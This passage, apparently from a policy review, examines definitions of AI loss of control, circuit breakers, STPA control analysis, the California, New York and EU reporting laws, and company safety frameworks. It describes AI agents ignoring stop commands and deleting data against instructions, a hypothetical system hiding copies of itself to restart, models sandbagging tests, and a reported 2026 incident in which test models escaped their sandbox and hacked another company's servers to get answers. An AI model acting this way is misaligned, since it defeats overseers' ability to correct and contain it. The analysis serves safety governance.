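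They then placed the 12 scenarios on a graph with two axes. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to stop the harm from continuing. From the graph, they derived three degrees:

- A deviation causes limited harm and is easy to contain. One of their examples is a coding agent that wiped a company's database after someone had told it not to change anything.
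- Bounded loss of control causes great damage and is hard to contain, but people can eventually do it. Eight of the 12 scenarios are of this kind, including attacks on infrastructure and engineered pandemics.
- Strict loss of control is as severe and permanent as possible. The other four scenarios are here, and all of them end in human extinction.

Stix and colleagues draw the line between a deviation and bounded loss of control at a cost of $1.4 billion. They took the figure from a 2011 US government assessment, which treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it cost at least $1 billion, and adjusted it for inflation. The same assessment used a threshold of $100 million for earthquakes, floods and attacks on physical infrastructure. Using that lower threshold would not have changed how the 12 scenarios were classified, since the least costly would cost about $30 billion,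 but it would change the classification of a real event that cost $500 million.

Both axes run from 0 to 100 in what Stix and colleagues openly call arbitrary units:

score = 100 × log₁₀(cost in dollars) / log₁₀(550 trillion)

The shop's $20,000 mishap would score 29, the $1.4 billion threshold scores 62, and the $30 billion scenario scores 71. Extinction scores 100 because it is priced at $550 trillion. Each ten-point increase means the cost is about 30 times higher, so the graph makes events look much closer together than they are. This has little effect on the argument, because a different scale would change the spacing of the scenarios without changing their order or moving any of them across a boundary.

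A much bigger problem is that Stix and colleagues used the same cost estimate for both axes. They reasoned that longer events usually cost more, and that the scenarios rarely gave enough detail to estimate persistence separately. Using two axes is a good idea, but the shared estimate puts every scenario on a diagonal line, so the graph really has only one dimension and doesn't test the idea. For example, a failure that stops electronic payments for a few hours might cost $5 billion, and a piece of AI-written malware that nobody can remove might cost $100 million a year for 50 years. Both cost $5 billion in total, so they would appear at the same point, with a score of 66 on each axis. But they need different mitigations: spare systems that can take over at once for the payment failure, and a way to remove the malware.

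Stix and colleagues also infer that deviations should not count as loss of control, because none of the 12 scenarios was that small. This is weak evidence, since they searched works about the implications of future AI progress, whose writers have little reason to describe a $20,000 accident. The practical case for leaving deviations out is stronger, since officials who want to prevent a national disaster need a term that does not also cover an unwanted purchase. Stix and colleagues add that some deviations may be early warnings, so someone should keep a record of them even with the narrower definition.

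The playbook's advice is to limit three things about how people use a system:

- The deployment context is the system's task and the place where it does it. An AI system that scans old documents for an army is much less dangerous than one that helps the same army choose targets.
- Affordances are the means a system has of affecting the world, such as internet access or an email account.
- Permissions are what people allow the system to do with those means.

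In the shop, the agent needed access to the order records (an affordance), but it did not need permission to delete them. It could have marked suspected duplicates for a person to remove. The agent might still have ignored the stop command, but for ten minutes it would only have been adding unwanted marks. For a few uses, such as direct control of nuclear weapons, Stix and colleagues advise against deployment whatever the benefits. (AI developers also have technical protocols for containing models that they do not trust.)

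The advice follows only loosely from the three degrees, since removing an unnecessary permission makes deviations, bounded losses and strict losses all less likely. Stix and colleagues chose these measures mainly because researchers do not agree on which AI capabilities could lead to a loss of control or at what level they become dangerous, whereas anyone can check a list of permissions today. They did draw on the scenarios to decide which settings to call high-stakes, such as critical infrastructure and the armed forces, but someone who rejected the classification could still accept the rest of the advice.

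Stix and colleagues expect restrictions on AI systems to become less effective over time. Restrictions make a system less useful, so companies and governments will be under pressure to relax them, and a more capable system might persuade people to grant it more access. They predict that society will eventually reach a "state of vulnerability", in which a system has enough capability and access to cause a loss of control as soon as something goes wrong. They think most paths from that state eventually lead to a loss of control.

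Whether safeguards will eventually fail depends on how the risk changes. A small constant risk adds up over time, as Ord points out, but if the risk started at 1% per year and people halved it every year, the total would never reach 2%. Stix and colleagues do not estimate the yearly risk or how fast safeguards might improve, so their argument is a good reason to keep improving safeguards but does not show that they will fail.

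### Circuit breakers and escalation

Gruetzemacher bases a plan for responding to a loss of control on the 2026 definition, which covers cases where regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. In the first case, people need a plan for containing the system and recovering. No such plan can help in the second, so people have to change the world beforehand so that the situation cannot arise.

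This is a clear case of a definition shaping a recommendation, since the plan's main division follows the alternatives that the definition joins with "or". But Gruetzemacher also explains that the definition suits the purpose because it limits the subject to catastrophic events. Someone who already wanted to write about emergency response had a good reason to choose that definition, so the influence probably ran both ways.

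The plan next divides the extremely costly cases by cause. An accidental loss of control might occur when many AI systems react to one another faster than people can follow. Gruetzemacher recommends circuit breakers for such cases, which are automatic cut-offs that people install in advance and can quickly reset. Stock exchanges similarly halt trading during a crash, and nuclear reactors shut down when a measurement leaves its safe range. Breaking the connection between the AI systems should be enough, because none of them is trying to restore it.

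In an adversarial loss of control, the system works against the people trying to contain it. For this case, Gruetzemacher recommends escalation, in which officials authorise increasingly severe measures one at a time and keep them in place until they have verified that the threat is gone. A quick reset would be dangerous because the system might, for example, have hidden copies of itself on home computers, with a small program that follows the news and restarts the system once people relax.

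| Severity | Response to an accident | Response to an adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Class 0 | Automatic kill switches and limits within one organisation | Closer monitoring and isolation of particular systems |
| Class 1 | Emergency shutdowns of AI systems and parts of the network across a country | Shutting down networks and denying access to computing |
| Class 2 | Coordinated shutdowns across several countries | Shutting down power and production |

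In the shop, the right response depends on why the agent ignored the command. It may have been in the middle of a long operation and not yet read the message, or it may have read the message and carried on so that it could finish its task. A circuit breaker would deal with the delay, but restarting an agent that was resisting would give it another chance to resist. The engineer sees the same thing in both cases, and Gruetzemacher's plan leaves out detection and verification, the steps that would tell them apart, as Gruetzemacher acknowledges. Until someone adds those steps, responders might do best to cut the system off automatically and restart it only after an investigation, though this would disrupt a power grid far more than a shop.

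Gruetzemacher wants circuit breakers to disconnect the AI system if the breakers themselves stop working. This is sensible for a system that trades shares, but less so for one that balances an electricity supply, unless people or simpler machines can take over immediately. Circuit breakers also suit sudden accidents much better than slow ones. Gruetzemacher classes gradual dependence on AI as an accidental loss of control too, but in a case like the benefits office, switching off the AI would not bring back the trained officials.

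Gruetzemacher expects that Class 2 containment measures would disrupt medical care, food and water for billions of people, and proposes using a class of measures only when the damage from the incident is about as large as the damage from the measures. If officials applied this rule to damage that had already happened, they would often act too late. Suppose an incident has done $1 billion of damage, the total doubles every day, and a shutdown would cost $500 billion. The damage would pass $500 billion after nine days, and a shutdown would then bring the total to about $1 trillion. A shutdown after three days would have kept the total to $508 billion.

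It would be better to compare the cost of a shutdown with the damage it is likely to prevent. If the incident could cause $10 trillion in damage, a $500 billion shutdown that is certain to work is worthwhile on average once the chance of that damage exceeds 5%. If the shutdown would work only half the time, the chance has to exceed 10%. Officials would have to estimate these numbers within hours for an event with no precedent. Wrong estimates could lead them to shut down hospitals for nothing or let the system spread until they could no longer stop it.

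Gruetzemacher recommends two kinds of preparation to make that choice less terrible. One is building resilience to the containment measures, for example with food reserves and backup power. If a shutdown would cost $50 billion instead of $500 billion, officials could justify it when the probability of a loss of control was a tenth as high, and would probably order it sooner. The reserves and backup power would also be useful in other disasters, so they are worth having even for someone who doubts that an AI system will ever escape control.

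The other kind of mitigation is meant to make otherwise impossible recoveries possible, though extremely costly. For example, manufacturers could build robots that stop working unless they regularly receive a coded authorisation from equipment that people control. Power stations could have physical shutdown switches that no software can override. The idea is that people do not have to outsmart a more intelligent system if they can make it depend on things it cannot get around by intelligence alone.

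A definition can hide the value of preparing to regain control. Under the 2026 wording, an event that people could reverse only at enormous cost is still a loss of control, although a less final one. Under the 2025 wording, a well-rehearsed plan for shutting down the power might count as a "clear path", so the same event would no longer be a loss of control. Anyone who compares risk estimates from before and after such preparations should check which wording the estimates are based on.

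Gruetzemacher says these measures are politically easier than slowing down AI development. That is plausible for food reserves but doubtful for robots, because every manufacturer in the world would have to comply, and a few exceptions could be enough for a hostile system. The approach also requires a complete list of the ways recovery could become impossible, and Gruetzemacher concedes that it is unclear who could manage such a project. Nobody can fully test the result, because that would require a very capable system to make a real attempt to take control.

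### Control as a property of the whole system

None of the five definitions explains what control is. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo et al., 2026) criticises the literature for this and defines control as the ability to set plausible goals and reliably achieve them. Control comes in degrees, and it depends on who is supposed to have it and at what level. The shop's engineer lost control of the agent for ten minutes, but the shop never lost control of its business, because it had a backup. People can also lose control when no AI system disobeys anyone. If a landlord's agent obeys the landlord perfectly and rejects every tenant's request, the tenants have lost control of their housing.

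Chin and colleagues accept that, by their definition, people have long been losing control in various ways. A farmer who loses a harvest to drought would count as having lost control. The definition is therefore poorly suited to deciding when to activate an emergency plan, but it is a useful reminder to ask whose control a paper is about.

In engineering, Leveson developed a theory of accidents called STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes) and a method of analysis based on it, STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis). In STAMP, accidents result from inadequate control. A system must stay within certain limits to be safe, and an accident becomes possible when the people, machines and rules that should enforce those limits fail to do so. In STAMP, loss of control is therefore part of the explanation of every accident rather than a special kind of disaster.

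STPA has four steps. Analysts list the losses they want to prevent and the hazardous states that could lead to them. They draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system, which commands go down and what information comes back. They look for commands that could be unsafe. Finally, they ask why each unsafe command might occur. A command can be unsafe in four ways, which the shop's stop command can illustrate:

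- Nobody gives the command when it is necessary.
- Someone gives it when it is unnecessary, and a correct clean-up stops halfway through.
- Someone gives it too early or too late.
- It lasts for the wrong length of time, and the agent restarts before anyone has found the fault.

Barrett and colleagues expect timing and duration to be particularly difficult with AI, because it can act much faster than the people in charge of it. Suppose the shop's monitoring software took 30 minutes to report the deletions, and the engineer then spent ten minutes getting a manager's permission to stop the agent. Including the ten minutes of disobedience, the agent would have deleted 5,000 genuine orders in 50 minutes. If it had obeyed at once, it would still have deleted 4,000. A test of the model would reveal only the disobedience, which caused a fifth of the damage. An STPA analysis would also identify the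 slow report and the need for permission, neither of which involves a broken part.

Carlucci and colleagues applied STPA and two related methods to an imaginary AI company that uses coding agents on its own software. They based the company on what real developers have published. They define loss of control here as being unable to reliably constrain, check, reverse or halt the agents' changes in time to prevent serious harm. Including "in time" improves on the other definitions, because a ten-minute delay is short for a shop with a backup but could be far too long if the agent is changing the software that monitors it.

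They found that the published documents describe monitoring and access controls in some detail, but often do not name the people responsible for them. The documents named no one with authority over four important actions, including pausing or restricting the agents. They named someone who could expand the use of a model but nobody who could reduce it. Companies may well have such people without saying so, but outsiders cannot check.

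Carlucci and colleagues also describe how good controls could gradually weaken through decisions that are each reasonable. Staff grant exceptions to access rules, turn off alerts that never seem to find anything, and review more and more code with the same number of people. As a result, safeguards that were meant to back one another up may all miss the same problem. A reviewer may also read the agent's explanation of its code first and end up checking whether the code matches the explanation instead of whether the code is safe.

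The remedies are mostly organisational. Carlucci and colleagues want developers to track figures such as the time between an alert and an intervention, the number and age of exceptions to access rules, and the amount of agent-written code per reviewer. They suggest publishing only summaries and giving auditors the full data in confidence, since the details could help an attacker.

These findings describe possible failures rather than observed ones. Carlucci and colleagues had no data from inside a company, and they say that other analysts might have drawn a different diagram and found different hazards. They don't rank the problems because they have no basis for estimating how likely or severe each one is, so a developer with limited time gets a long list and little help choosing from it. Their account of how controls wear away also assumes that nobody is trying to weaken them, so it would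 need changes to cover an agent that deliberately evades its monitors.

STPA can include an AI system that has its own goals. In one example from Barrett and colleagues, a person has a kill switch, but the system obeys it only when obeying does not interfere with those goals. Control fails partly because the person has mistaken beliefs about the system. If those beliefs come from tests in which obeying did not interfere with the system's goals, more tests of the same kind will not correct them.

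Barrett and colleagues studied only a simple arrangement, in which a person controls a process that contains AI, and left out groups of interacting agents. They do not know whether the method would work for systems much more intelligent than people. There may be no arrangement of commands and feedback that could control such a system. They suggest that an analysis could be useful even then, because it could show designers that they should not build the system.

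## Definitions of failure in laws and company safety frameworks

A legal definition of failure determines when a company has to act and what the state can fine it for, while a definition in a research paper can only support a recommendation. Recent laws on advanced AI usually contain one definition of a possible disaster that developers must assess and another of an event that they must report.

### California and New York

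California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It applies to "frontier developers", which have trained or started training a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Its heaviest duties apply only to large frontier developers, which had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year.

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion in property damage. In that incident, the model must also do one of three things:

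- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

The definition's threshold of 50 people is a political choice. Because the definition also requires a "single incident", a hundred separate cyberattacks that each did $50 million in damage would not meet it, even though the total damage would be $5 billion. A gradual loss of human influence would not meet it either, because it does not happen in a single incident.

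The law also defines a critical safety incident, which is any of the following:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights without permission, or alters or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury. (Definitions of loss of control differ widely, and SB 53 does not choose one.)
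- A model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Tests designed to bring out this behaviour are exempt.

Large developers must publish a framework describing how they identify dangerous capabilities, apply mitigations and respond to incidents. They must summarise their risk assessments when they release a model, and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from using their models internally. Any frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The public can also report incidents through a portal described on the office's *California Cybersecurity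 Integration Center* page.

California requires large developers to follow their own safety frameworks but does not tell them which mitigations to use. In February 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of breaking this rule. The group said that OpenAI had released a model with high cybersecurity risk without the special safeguards its framework called for to stop such models from acting deceptively or sabotaging safety research. OpenAI disputed this reading of its framework. The law gives developers some reason to promise less, because a company with a less demanding framework is harder to accuse of violating it.

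The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, or 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company that could face it. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but the law sets no penalty for failing to do so.

New York's RAISE Act (Responsible AI Safety and Education Act) will take effect on January 1, 2027, with penalties that rise to $3 million for repeat violations. Its current text, from the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), copies both of California's definitions almost word for word. The main difference is the reporting deadline. In New York, developers must report an incident within 72 hours of knowing enough to reasonably believe that one has happened. If a developer has good grounds for that belief on the 3rd of the month and confirms it on the 12th, the report would be due by the 6th in New York. In California, it would be due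 by the 18th or the 27th, depending on which date counts as the discovery.

New York's first version of the law was stricter in that it barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of "critical harm." TechRepublic's *RAISE Act* explains that the threshold for such harm was 100 people killed or badly hurt, or $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the bill was not specific enough and signed it in December 2025 after legislators agreed to changes. The amendments, which she signed in March 2026, brought the law into line with California's, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). They changed the definition of critical harm only slightly but removed the ban. Instead of having to prevent critical harm, developers now have to disclose how they assess the risk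 of it.

Illinois has since enacted a law of the same general kind, as described in AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

### The European Union and the OECD

The EU's AI Act of 2024 defines its larger category, systemic risk, as a risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models that has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread widely. The definition sets no threshold for deaths or financial damage. The Act presumes that a model is capable enough if its developer trained it with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's figure. Since August 2025, developers of these models have had to assess and mitigate systemic risks. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

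A serious incident under the Act can be much smaller. One death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights is enough. Disruption of critical infrastructure counts only if it is both serious and irreversible, so a power cut that engineers repair in two days might not qualify unless it also caused one of the other harms. Developers must report serious incidents "without undue delay". The Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply, sets deadlines of 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for serious cybersecurity breaches, 10 for deaths and 15 for most other harm.

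The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, published definitions in 2024 meant to help governments count AI incidents and hazards in the same way. An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm, such as an injury, a violation of rights or damage to property. An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to an AI incident. The harm does not have to be serious, and the definitions are not binding.

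| Definition | Threshold | Who must act | When | Duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risk (California; New York from 2027) | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident | Large frontier developers | At release, and regularly for internal use | Assess, disclose and follow their own framework |
| Critical safety incident (California) | Death or bodily injury from stolen weights or loss of control, harm from a catastrophic risk, or dangerous deception | All frontier developers | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | Report |
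| Critical safety incident (New York from 2027) | Same as California | All frontier developers | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | Report |
| Systemic risk (EU) | Significant impact on the EU market, with no number | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models | Before and after release | Assess and mitigate |
| Serious incident (EU) | One death, or serious harm of several other kinds | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models | 2 to 15 days under the Code | Report, including any corrective measures |
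| AI incident (OECD) | Any harm of the listed kinds | Nobody | No deadline | None |
| AI hazard (OECD) | Harm is plausible but has not happened | Nobody | No deadline | None |

### Assessment before release, reporting afterwards

The table suggests that severity thresholds lead to assessment before release, and incident definitions lead to reporting afterwards. This makes sense because before release there are usually no events to report, only possible ones to assess. The main duties in the California, New York and EU laws follow this pattern, but the texts contain several exceptions.

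SB 53's threshold for a catastrophic risk also affects reporting, because one kind of critical safety incident is harm from a catastrophic risk. If a model destroys property but hurts no one, the law normally requires a report only if the damage exceeds $1 billion. Large developers must also keep assessing the models they use internally, even if they never release them, and incident reports must include whether the incident involved internal use.

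The clause on deception is the clearest exception, since it requires a report before any harm has happened. It is close to the OECD's idea of a hazard, but limited to one kind of behaviour. A developer can only comply if it notices that a model is deceiving it, so this clause, unlike the other three, gives developers a reason to invest in monitoring. It could also discourage companies from looking closely for deception, because they have nothing to report if they never find it.

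In Europe, the duty to mitigate continues after release. None of the texts directly requires a developer to compensate victims or repair the damage, although other laws may. New York's law comes closest to addressing recovery because it lets its regulator ask for more information about what happens after an incident.

The emphasis on disclosure is partly deliberate. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains that SB 53 is meant to generate evidence for later policies, because acting too early could entrench rules that do not work and acting too late could leave people exposed. If so, legislators wanted reports first and needed to define what to report. California's first annual summary of incidents is due from January 2027, so it is too early to judge whether the reports are useful.

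### An attack that nobody had to report

In July 2026, some OpenAI models escaped the environment where the company was testing their hacking ability and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, apparently to find the answers to the test. Mission Local reported that about 1,200 AI agents found a message board where they could coordinate, and that 700 joined the attack. According to KQED, Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI linked it to the test.

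At a hearing in August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. The attack clearly did not fit three of the four kinds of incident. No injuries came to light, which rules out the clauses on stolen weights and loss of control, and nothing suggests that the damage came near $1 billion.

The deception clause is harder to dismiss. The test was designed to bring out hacking, not escape, so the exemption for tests may not apply. But the models escaped by exploiting a security flaw, and it isn't obvious that this counts as a deceptive technique against OpenAI. It is also debatable whether the escape showed a materially increased catastrophic risk.

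Suppose the attack had been much worse, destroying $990 million of property without hurting anyone. OpenAI would still not have had to report it under California's or New York's law unless the deception clause applied. With $20 million more damage, it would have had to report the attack within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. In the EU, the $990 million attack would probably have counted as a serious incident because of the harm to property, and under the Code OpenAI would have had 5 days to report it as a cybersecurity breach. The OECD would call it an incident at any of these amounts.

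The security flaw and the missing safeguards would have been the same however much damage the attack did. Attacks that do little damage could teach nearly as much about preventing the next one as attacks that do a lot, and they will probably be more common. A threshold based on damage saves officials from reading thousands of trivial reports, but it also leaves out events like this one. The deception clause suggests a solution, which is to require reports of certain behaviour, such as breaking out of a test environment, regardless of the damage.

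OpenAI asked California for something similar in August. It wanted the law to require developers to monitor models during training and testing for serious incidents such as breaking into computer systems (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, 2026). One expert told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the cost of such rules could also hold back OpenAI's competitors. In September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety plans (CalMatters, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026).

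Although OpenAI stayed below the reporting threshold, California sued the company in November, alleging that it had misled the public about how unsafe its products were (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). The state's attorney general called the attack "entirely foreseeable".

### Danger defined by what a model could do

The frameworks that California requires are mostly built around capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a company considers a model dangerous without stronger safeguards. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, found such thresholds in every policy it studied for *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The thresholds cover abilities such as helping to develop biological weapons, carrying out cyberattacks and automating AI research.

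A company typically first works out how a model could contribute to a disaster and which abilities the model would need to do so. It then tests each new model for those abilities. If a model comes close to the threshold for one of them, the company has to protect the weights better against theft and add safeguards, such as filters, before release.

Capabilities are practical to measure because a company can test them before release, whereas the eventual harm depends on people it will never meet. But measuring capabilities strongly steers effort toward good tests for each listed ability and safeguards that the company can switch on when a model shows that ability. The tests don't reflect measures that make society less vulnerable. If a country stockpiles vaccines, a model that can help make a virus becomes less dangerous, but its test score stays the same.

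Thresholds can also turn small differences in capability into large differences in safeguards. Suppose a company adds filters once a model can correctly explain 60% of the steps in making a weapon. A model that scores 58% gets only basic safeguards, while its successor, at 62%, also gets the filters, although the two are almost equally dangerous. If the test can be wrong by five points, the first model may already have been above the threshold.

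The thresholds sometimes lead companies to pause work. In August 2026, OpenAI said that its upcoming model Astra had reached a critical threshold for cyberattacks, and that it had paused some internal work on the model until it had stronger security controls. But the attack on Hugging Face happened during a test of the same ability that the thresholds cover. A framework that adds safeguards only after a test cannot prevent an accident during the test, so the tests need safeguards too.

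A company can argue that a model is safe because it lacks the ability to do serious damage, because safeguards would stop it, or because its training has given it acceptable aims. For a model below every threshold, a framework relies mainly on the model's lack of ability, which is the least durable of these reasons because every improvement in the models weakens it. If safeguards keep the risk low, the company can reuse much of the argument for its next model, after checking that they still work. Even if the current risk is low, a company that relies on its models' limited abilities needs better monitoring and better evidence about their aims before they become much more capable.

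### The objection about unreasonable confidence

Some critics think company safety frameworks claim more knowledge than anyone has. In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer (2025) reviewed the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They argue that most projects have limited consequences. A bridge collapse won't kill a billion people, and the bridge's engineers can estimate the worst case reasonably well. AI developers cannot, and some of them talk openly about human extinction.

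In that situation, Collman and colleagues argue, a framework should cover more than a list of known dangers. It should also allow for dangers that nobody has thought of and for tests that miss the listed ones. A test shows only the minimum a model can do, because someone may later find a way to make the model do more, or the model may have deliberately done badly. Yet the frameworks often treat a company's measurements as the truth. Collman and colleagues show this by adding the missing words to quotations from the frameworks. For example, they insert "we assess to" where Google DeepMind refers to models that "pose risks of severe harm".

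Collman and colleagues' best example is Anthropic's treatment of persuasion. In its framework, Anthropic acknowledged that highly persuasive AI might be dangerous but left it out of the company's commitments because nobody understood it well enough. In the same framework, Anthropic promised a compelling case that it was not overlooking any substantial threat. Collman and colleagues point out that poor understanding of a danger is no evidence that it is small. They also criticise Anthropic for dropping an earlier commitment to plan its finances so that it could afford to pause training.

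They want companies to estimate the total risk, including the risk from unknown dangers, and to stop if it exceeds the expected benefits. An example with invented numbers shows what this adds. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new model has one of the dangerous abilities on a company's list. The tests miss such an ability 20% of the time, in which case the model gets no extra safeguards. If the tests find it, the safeguards fail 5% of the time. The chance that the model has a dangerous ability without working safeguards is:

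10% × (20% + 80% × 5%) = 2.4%

Missed abilities account for 2 of those 2.4 percentage points. Halving the safeguards' failure rate would reduce the total only to 2.2%, while halving the number of missed abilities would reduce it to about 1.5%. An independent 3% chance of a danger that is not on the framework's list would raise the total to about 5.3%, more than half of it from that unlisted danger.

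Collman and colleagues reviewed frameworks dating from December 2023 to March 2025. Companies have revised several of them since, so particular criticisms may be out of date. The review's broader complaint also applies to the newer state laws. Under California's law, a catastrophic risk has to be "foreseeable", so a developer could comply fully without considering dangers that nobody has foreseen.

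Collman and colleagues, like Yudkowsky and Soares, expect superintelligence to end in disaster, so they believe an honest estimate would show that developers should not continue. A more optimistic reader can still accept their demand for numbers, since an optimist should be able to state the estimate that justifies continuing.

### Explicit risk models

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes how developers could produce such numbers. A risk model combines scenarios, which trace each step from a source of danger to the harm, with estimates of each scenario's likelihood and severity. On this view, a capability score is an input to the risk model, not a measure of risk.

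Suppose that criminals make 500 attempts a year to break into hospitals' computers, 2% succeed, and each success costs $20 million. The expected damage is $200 million a year. If a new AI model raised the success rate to 3%, it would add $100 million a year. If the hospitals repaired their software in time to keep the rate at 2%, the same AI model would add nothing. A framework based on capabilities would treat the two situations alike, because the AI model's test score is the same in both, while a risk model would count repairing hospital software as a mitigation.

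Touzet and colleagues also stress that risks can depend on one another. If 60 of the hospitals used the same faulty program, a single attack could hit all of them and cost $1.2 billion, more than California's threshold. Someone who treated the break-ins as independent would consider such an event almost impossible.

Risk models answer part of the objection well, because a company that uses one has to state its assumptions, including how often it expects its tests to miss something, and critics can then dispute the numbers. They help less when losses have no clear bound. In the earlier example, if the unlisted danger, which has a 3% chance of occurring, would kill 100 people, the expected number of deaths is 3, but if it would kill everyone, the expected number is about 240 million. The result depends almost entirely on a guess about severity, and the 3% is also a guess. Carlucci and colleagues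 gave up on estimating the risk of loss of control for similar reasons. Testing also cannot easily prove that a failure rate is extremely low.

Touzet and colleagues recognise that averages are not enough for the worst events. They found that nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations all combine estimates of probability with firm guarantees against unacceptable events, and they want the same for AI. Nobody can yet give such guarantees for current models because their internal workings are too poorly understood, so Touzet and colleagues call for research on systems whose safety people can verify. Until that research succeeds, risk models will be most useful for dangers with familiar steps, such as cybercrime, and least useful for the dangers that most worry Collman and colleagues.

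Companies also have an incentive to choose numbers that suit them. Touzet and colleagues suggest that developers build the risk models, independent experts audit them, and regulators compare the results with a limit society has set in advance. The EU's Code of Practice already calls for companies to model systemic risks, but lets them propose their own criteria for acceptable risk. The California and New York laws specify how severe an event must be to count as a catastrophe, but they set no probability at which a developer has to stop, whether its published estimate is 1 in 100 or 1 in 100,000.

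## Does the definition decide the recommendation? What counts of papers and mitigations show

Legislators write a definition and a duty into the same text, which makes the connection between them clearer than it usually is in research papers. If definitions of failure steer recommendations, then across many documents, people who fear a single catastrophe should recommend different measures from people who count errors. Several groups have counted what safety frameworks recommend, what companies and courts do after an incident, and what researchers publish. None recorded how each document defines failure, so their counts test the claim only indirectly.

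### What frameworks recommend

Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations*, collected 831 mitigations from 13 documents of 2023 to 2025. These include the first International AI Safety Report, a draft of the EU's Code of Practice, a California bill that preceded SB 53, and guidance from the US and British governments. The researchers extracted the mitigations by hand, after finding that language models sometimes invented, merged or missed them, and sorted nearly all of them into 23 kinds. Seven of the kinds are:

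| Kind of measure | Mitigations (of 831) | Documents that include it (of 13) |
|---|---|---|
| Testing and auditing | 127 | 12 |
| Risk management | 125 | 13 |
| Monitoring after release | 50 | 9 |
| Incident response and recovery | 30 | 9 |
| Incident reporting | 30 | 11 |
| Model alignment | 9 | 5 |
| Staged deployment | 8 | 5 |

Recovery looks less neglected in a count of documents than in a count of mitigations. Testing mitigations outnumber recovery mitigations by about four to one, but the last column shows that 12 documents include testing and 9 include recovery. The number of mitigations depends heavily on how finely a document divides its advice, and two documents, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology and the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, supply 373 of the 831. If one of them lists ten kinds of test separately and puts all its advice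 on recovery in one item, the ratio mostly reflects how someone drafted the list.

The categories also don't correspond to prevention, detection and recovery. For example, an audit that detects a fault before release also prevents harm if the developer then delays the release. Saeri and colleagues chose widely discussed documents, most of them about the most advanced general-purpose models, and they warn that how often a measure appears does not show how important it is.

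Four of the 13 documents do not link their mitigations to particular risks, and two link them only implicitly. When a document recommends audits without naming what they should prevent, readers cannot tell whether a definition of failure led to the recommendation.

### What people do after an incident

Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Fails, What Works?*, started from real incidents instead. They took 9,705 news articles from three databases, including the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC Repository, and had the language model GPT-5-mini extract what anyone had done in response. It found responses in 6,893 of the articles. The model then gave each of these texts up to five labels, choosing from the 23 existing kinds of mitigation and nine new ones.

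Of the 23,994 labels, 9,629 (40%) belonged to the new kinds. The paper reports this as a 67% increase over the 14,365 old labels. The new kinds include withdrawing a product or feature, going to court, paying compensation and investigating what went wrong. Air Canada, for example, suspended its chatbot after an incident that cost the airline $482 in refunds, plus legal costs.

This contrast fits the central claim. Someone who writes a framework is considering failures that might happen, so testing for them makes sense. A journalist usually writes about harm that has already happened, when the available responses are withdrawals, lawsuits and payments.

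But the choice of sources would produce much of the contrast however people defined failure. If tests and filters stopped 900 of 1,000 harmful events and newspapers reported only the other 100, every response in the newspapers would follow a failure, even though most of the events had been prevented. The sources also cover responses by different people. News reports include actions by courts and victims, such as lawsuits, while frameworks mostly offer advice to developers, which wouldn't include suing them.

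The two datasets also differ in what they count as a mitigation. Saeri and colleagues count only actions that reduce a risk. Popchanovska and colleagues include denial, in which a company rejects responsibility or disputes that any harm occurred, although they acknowledge that its purpose is to limit liability. In one of their examples, about disturbing videos on YouTube Kids, the extracted mitigations begin with an apology and include the company's statement that thousands of people would be working to flag such content.

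Some of the new kinds of response may belong in the older category of incident response and recovery, which covers measures that contain harm and restore safe operation. Withdrawing a dangerous feature, for example, seems to contain harm. If the researchers had put withdrawals in that category, they would have found fewer responses that the frameworks had missed.

The machine labelling adds more uncertainty. The researchers checked 300 labelled texts by hand and revised the model's instructions until they were satisfied. Different instructions changed each category's share by only 1% to 3%, so the labels were stable. They could still be wrong, because a model that mistook every apology for a change of policy would be just as stable. The researchers also counted texts rather than incidents, so a widely reported case could count many times. In the 2,812 articles that mention no response, the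 company may have repaired its system without telling a journalist.

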